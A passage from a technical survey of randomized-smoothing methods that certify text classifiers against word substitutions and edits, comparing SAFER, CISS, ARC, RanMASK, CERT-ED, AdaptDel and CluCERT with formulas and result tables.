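from the measured lead, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.01$. With two classes, the correction is 0.046, which raises the required vote in the example from 69% to about 71.3%.

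### What SAFER can certify

SAFER's main experiments allow every word to change at once, which makes the condition hard to meet unless the overlaps are close to 1. If 33 words can change and each overlap is 0.9, $q$ is 0.97, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. With overlaps of 0.99, $q$ is 0.28, and 78% of the vote suffices.

Ye and colleagues get large overlaps by building the noise sets from chains of synonyms. They link every word to its synonyms, those synonyms to theirs, and so on. If the resulting cluster has fewer than 100 words, every member's noise set is the whole cluster, so the overlap is exactly 1 and swaps within the cluster can't affect the vote. This is a randomized version of merging synonyms into one symbol. In larger clusters, each word's noise set contains the 100 members closest to it, so the sets of two synonyms may differ.

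The size limit $K$ on noise sets trades accuracy for stability, as a convolutional network on IMDb shows.

| Limit on noise set, $K$ | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At $K = 1{,}000$, the vote is very stable, but the copies have lost much of the review's meaning. With the best setting, SAFER's certified accuracy was slightly higher than the 79.74% that Jia and colleagues reached with interval training on the same lists. Using BERT raised SAFER's certified accuracy to 87.35%. One attack reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% on clean text to 20.1%.

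These results depend heavily on the synonym lists. Zhao and colleagues reran SAFER with the lists of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated, and certified only 69.20% of IMDb reviews. They also used a stricter confidence level, 99.9%, but they attribute SAFER's loss of accuracy to the noise sets, because long chains of synonyms connect unrelated words. Merging synonyms fails for the same reason.

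### Adding noise to a vector instead

Zhao and colleagues avoid word noise with a method called CISS, which combines smoothing with interval bounds. A shallow convolutional network first turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds work well on so few layers, and they give a distance $\hat R$ that no permitted substitution can move the vector beyond. CISS then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the vector and passes many noisy versions to the rest of the model, which includes BERT. If the correct class gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, the majority is safe whenever

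$$\hat R \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$ and 97.7% of the votes, for example, the vector can safely move a distance of 2. Training pushes $\hat R$ down and the safe distance up.

The table shows certified accuracies using Jia and colleagues' word substitution lists, with no limit on the number of swaps. CISS used 30,000 noisy versions of each text.

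| Method | Model | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Convolutional network | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER | BERT | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | Convolutional encoder, then BERT | 90.58% | 76.45% |

CISS still classified 78.29% of IMDb reviews correctly under attack, so few robust reviews went uncertified. Unlike SAFER, though, CISS can't be applied to a finished model without further training, because its encoder has to be trained to keep the intervals narrow. It uses interval bounds only in the part of the network where they still work.

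### ARC against SAFER

Zhang and colleagues ran ARC and SAFER on the same bidirectional LSTMs, using IMDb reviews and SAFER's synonym lists. They set SAFER's risk of a false certificate to 1%.

| Training | One swap: ARC | One swap: SAFER | Two swaps: ARC | Two swaps: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 82.0% | 87.2% | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Data augmentation | 0.2% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 89.7% |

ARC and SAFER certify different classifiers. ARC's proof covers the LSTM itself, run once on the text, while SAFER's covers the majority vote over altered copies of the text, which may be robust where the LSTM isn't. SAFER's lead of 7.1 points with two swaps therefore reflects both the difference between the classifiers and the looseness of the two bounds. The experiment can't separate these effects, so the lead doesn't measure how often ARC failed to certify a review on which the LSTM was robust.

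SAFER's guarantee is also weaker than ARC's. If the vote is not robust at a text, SAFER still has up to a 1% chance of certifying it, while ARC's bounds carry no such risk. This matters for an individual certificate but hardly affects the comparison, because false certificates should account for at most about 0.13 percentage points of the 86.7% of reviews certified, on average.

ARC needs much less computation than SAFER. With a limit of two swaps, ARC takes about as much work as ten ordinary runs of the LSTM, while SAFER needs thousands of runs. The smoothed classifier also needs many runs for each prediction, because it takes a vote, while an LSTM certified by ARC needs only one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tries to reduce the computation for smoothing certificates from a baseline of about 2,000 runs per input. It uses a proxy that needs less computation, but the proxy's guarantee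 holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

In return, smoothing works on networks that weren't trained for narrow bounds. ARC certified almost none of the reviews for the LSTM trained with data augmentation, but SAFER certified more reviews for that LSTM than for the one trained with ARC. Random substitutions in training prepare a network for smoothing, which combines the network's predictions on randomly substituted copies of a review.

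### Certificates without synonym lists

SAFER and CISS both need to know which synonyms an attacker may use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, remove that assumption with a method called RanMASK. Each copy hides a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, behind a mask symbol. If all the words an attacker changed are hidden, the copy is the same as one of the original text, whatever the new words are. For a text of $L$ words with $k$ left visible, the share of copies that show at least one of $d$ changed words is

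$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{L-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}$$

If 90% of a 40-word text is masked, four words stay visible in each copy. One changed word appears in 10% of the copies, and at least one of five changed words appears in 42.7%. The correct class would need more than 92.7% of the vote for the prediction to be safe against any five changes.

Zeng and colleagues lower this requirement by multiplying $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$. An attacker can only remove votes that were correct, so $\beta$ is the share of correct answers among copies in which an attacked position is visible. They estimated $\beta$ for random positions, found it close to the overall vote share, and used that share instead, but an attacker chooses which positions to change. Suppose 30% of the words stay visible, and the model is always right when one decisive word is visible but only 65% of the time otherwise. The correct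 class then gets 75.5% of the vote. Under the estimate, it can lose at most 30% of that, which leaves 52.9%, so the text is certified. But replacing the decisive word could remove all 30 points, which would leave 45.5% and flip the answer.

RanMASK's reported results are therefore estimates, not strict guarantees. With RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, the median number of arbitrary word changes certified was five on AG News (news items sorted by topic), with 91.1% clean accuracy, and two on SST2 (sentiment classification), with 83.3%. Sentiment often depends on a few words, which heavy masking hides.

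To cover insertions and deletions as well, *CERT-ED* deletes words at random instead of masking them, so copies of texts with different lengths can match. If each word disappears with probability $p$, all $r$ changed words disappear together with probability $p^r$, and the same reasoning as in SAFER gives

$$g(x,y) - g(x,y') > 2\,(1 - p^r)$$

The certificate covers any mixture of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions. At a deletion rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits. On IMDb, the median certified radius was two edits, and clean accuracy was 88.26%, compared with 93.47% for RoBERTa without smoothing.

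*AdaptDel* raises that ceiling by deleting a larger share of longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognisable. With a target of 25 remaining words, it deletes 90% of a 250-word text and 97.5% of a 1,000-word text. The ceiling for substitutions is then 6 for the shorter text and 27 for the longer one. The proof is harder because an attacker's insertions and deletions change the text's length, which changes the deletion rate.

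These are probably the strongest recent certificates for pretrained text classifiers. The experiments used RoBERTa on four tasks, including IMDb and spam detection, with 1,000 copies for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate. Compared with earlier methods, the mean number of certified edits rose by more than 50% on average, while clean accuracy fell by at most two points. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only four or five more edits, since each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by $10^6$ to $10^7$ in CERT-ED's results.

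None of this ranks AdaptDel against SAFER, because a few arbitrary edits don't include swapping thirty words for synonyms, which SAFER's certificates cover.

### Language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can also be applied to language models that are available only as a service. Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies of each text at 95% confidence. For their method, CluCERT, they reported an average radius of 1.58 changed words on SST2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 in the same setting.

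CluCERT's radii are hard to accept as guarantees. The proof requires two copies to be identical whenever all of the attacker's words are hidden, but CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a substitute for that word, so the attacker's word can still influence the copy. Before counting votes, CluCERT also discards copies whose meaning falls outside the largest cluster, and an attack could change which copies it discards. Finally, a language model shortens the text before any words are hidden, and the radius counts only changes to the shortened version.

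Other work applies smoothing to safety. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of a prompt to certify that a limited number of changed tokens can't alter a model's safety behaviour. It assumes the attacker can't change the tokens that give the prompt its structure, and it counts changes in a prompt of fixed length, so added tokens need separate treatment. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a yes-or-no decision against token changes and small continuous changes to a second input at the same time.
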